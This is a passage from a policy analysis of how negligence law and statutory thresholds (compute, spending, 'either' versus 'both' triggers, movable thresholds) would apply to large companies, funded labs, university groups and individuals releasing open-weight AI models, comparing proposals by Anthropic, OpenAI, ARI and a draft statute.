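The victim also has to prove that the release caused the harm. Thousands of altered models are online, so the victim may never learn which one the attacker used. Even if the victim does, the individual who released it can argue that the attacker would otherwise have downloaded another.

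A victim who can't collect from the individual will try to collect from the original developer. But American courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's crime. New York's highest court held in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) that gun makers owed no general duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The developer of an open-weight model could make a similar argument, and add that someone else had removed the model's safeguards.

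Under Hand's formula, a developer is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the losses it would have prevented on average. Suppose stronger safeguards would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. They would have prevented $5 million in losses on average, so it was careless to leave them out. But if anyone can strip the safeguards for $300, they prevent nothing, and the only effective precaution was to keep the weights private. A court that called publication itself careless would in effect ban the most capable open-weight models, and most judges would rather leave that decision to legislators.

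*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, would direct courts to consider how the developer distributed a model and who had "material control" over it, meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the setting where it did harm. Once weights are public, neither the original developer nor the individual who altered them has such control over an attacker's copy, because the attacker runs it on their own machine. The draft creates no presumption either way, but a judge who relied heavily on this factor would leave only the attacker liable. Yet the danger usually comes from the decision to publish, which the developer and the individual each fully controlled.

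A law can also weaken negligence claims by protecting developers that comply with it. Weil and colleagues consider such safe harbours a risky bet while nobody knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. Without a safe harbour, lawsuits can still reach a developer whose size exempts it from the statute.

### "Either" and "both"

A statute can also attach different duties to different triggers. For example, any developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train, or showed a dangerous ability in tests, might have to test it, publish the results and secure the weights, while only developers that had spent $1 billion would need outside audits. A lab that had spent that much on such a model would owe both sets of duties even if it had no revenue.

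Whether a law requires developers to pass both a compute test and a spending test, or just one of them, changes its coverage more than most of the thresholds do. If 20 developers pass the compute test, 15 pass the spending test and ten pass both, a law requiring both covers ten developers and a law requiring either covers 25.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) have each made proposals about whom to cover. The table compares these proposals with Ball's draft, assuming that the lab spends its $2 billion evenly over three years.

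| Proposal | Whom the main safety duties would cover | Funded lab |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Large frontier developers; its examples were about $100 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending | Probably exempt |
| Ball's draft statute, 2025 | Developers that spent $1 billion on AI research within 36 months | Covered after 18 months |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | The most capable models and "large frontier developers", with no figures | Unclear |
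| ARI, August 2026 | Developers that trained a model with 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year | Covered in the year of its big training run |

Anthropic offered its figures as examples for discussion and wanted officials to review them periodically. Covering developers that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold usually helps close gaps, but this test misses the lab, which has no revenue and spends only about $670 million a year. Ball's draft applies the same $1 billion spending threshold over a longer period, which covers the lab. But the draft gives a newly covered developer 120 days to publish a safety framework, counted from when its audited accounts first show the spending, and those accounts may appear months after the money was spent.

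Ball also gives a good example of an "either" test for a different duty. Developers would have to publish a description of how a language model should behave. This duty would apply if the developer designed the model mainly for children, or if the developer had at least 25 million monthly users and children might foreseeably be among them. The rule would therefore cover small companies whose products carry an obvious risk, as well as large companies whose reach creates the risk. Ball's definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a model, so an individual who adapted one for children would have this duty too.

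OpenAI wants a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, yearly audits of large frontier developers, and no unnecessary barriers for start-ups and researchers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the protection for start-ups and researchers depends on a threshold OpenAI never defines. She adds that OpenAI's proposed incident reporting relies on developers being able to see how people use their models, so it would largely miss open-weight releases. OpenAI would also bar states from regulating the same risks, so if Congress set the threshold too high, no state could cover the developers below it.

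ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law that would deliberately cover only "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers". States could go further than the federal law, and complying with it would not make a developer immune from lawsuits. Both provisions leave other ways to reach developers the federal law exempts.

Today, nearly every developer that passes the compute test in a given year also passes ARI's spending test, because 10^26 operations cost about $139 million at the rental price used earlier. But like Ball and Ramakrishnan's yearly trigger, the spending test can end a developer's duties while people are still using the model.

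Open-source developers care more about what counts as a release than about the exact figures. In July 2023, a group including Hugging Face, GitHub and the research non-profit EleutherAI asked European legislators not to impose duties on people merely for developing open-source components together and putting them in public repositories. The group also wanted a workable exemption for research, and requirements for large models that fitted the developer's circumstances. Their case is strong for the university group, which can't know what every user will build. But the same exemption would also protect somebody who uploads a model with its safeguards removed, unless a separate conduct rule applies.

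Weil and colleagues suggest a compromise that would generally exempt open-source models but let regulators narrow the exemption. To do so, regulators would have to show that open models materially increased a specific risk, that lighter measures would not be enough, and that the restriction was narrow. Gathering that proof takes time, and weights published in the meantime would stay public.

### Thresholds that can fall

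The official in charge of the FRONTIER Act's thresholds could only raise them. ARI proposes that the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it, often downward, as compute becomes a less reliable indicator of a model's abilities.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls r-fold a year and the regulator reviews the threshold every t years, the threshold can be too high by a factor of r^t before the next review. With reviews every two years, that factor is 9 if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year and 100 if it falls 10-fold. Reviews every six months would keep the factor to about 3 even at the faster rate.

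Businesses object that they can't plan around a threshold that changes, and opponents of regulation fear that officials will keep extending their own powers. Weil and colleagues answer both objections with limits written into the statute: reviews on a predictable schedule, a list of the evidence officials must consider, advance notice, and a clause stating the law's purpose. Their sample clause would let officials extend coverage only to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. A regulator could then lower the threshold to cover more models with a dangerous ability, but not to regulate ordinary chatbots.

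A movable compute threshold achieves little if the law also exempts developers that spend less than a fixed amount. Suppose ARI's regulator lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, which cost about $14 million. A developer that spent $14 million on one such model and little else would still be exempt, because it had not spent $100 million. ARI also wants the regulator eventually to define frontier models by their abilities, but the developer of a cheap model with a dangerous ability would still be exempt. To cover these developers, the regulator needs the power to change the spending threshold as well, or the statute needs to cover any developer that meets either the model test or the spending test.

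Lowering the threshold isn't a sensible way to reach the individual. The threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to about 2 x 10^20 operations, and the law would then cover almost anyone who had fine-tuned a language model.

### The four releasers under each design

The table assumes that the large company, the funded lab and the individual have each released a general-purpose model that could help with a serious cyberattack. It assumes that the university group's model could not. For mixed triggers, it uses the example above, in which 10^26 operations or a dangerous test result triggers basic duties and $1 billion in spending triggers audits.

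| Design | Large company | Funded lab | University group | Individual | Main error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on tools made for a harmful purpose | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught unless the purpose is clear | Misses dangerous models with legitimate uses |
| Duties on hosting sites | Only if it uses such a site | Only if it uses such a site | Host may remove the model by mistake | Host can remove the model | Copies survive elsewhere |
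| Negligence | Can pay | Can pay until its money runs out | University may have to pay | Can't pay | Acts after the harm, and proof is difficult |
| Mixed triggers | All duties | All duties once it has spent $1 billion | None | Basic duties, if the law counts modifiers and someone tests the model | Misses models that nobody tests |
| Compute threshold lowered to 10^24 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Burdens harmless research and misses cheap modifications |

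The funded lab's exemption is the easiest to close, using either a mixed trigger or a spending test with no revenue condition. The university group mostly faces the opposite risk of being restricted unnecessarily, either by an overcautious host or by a threshold that has fallen too low.

When an individual releases a dangerous altered model, the host can take it down within hours of a complaint, and a prosecutor may eventually prove recklessness, but anyone who downloaded it before the takedown still has it. Only the original developer could have acted earlier, by testing before it published the weights how easily others could remove the safeguards.
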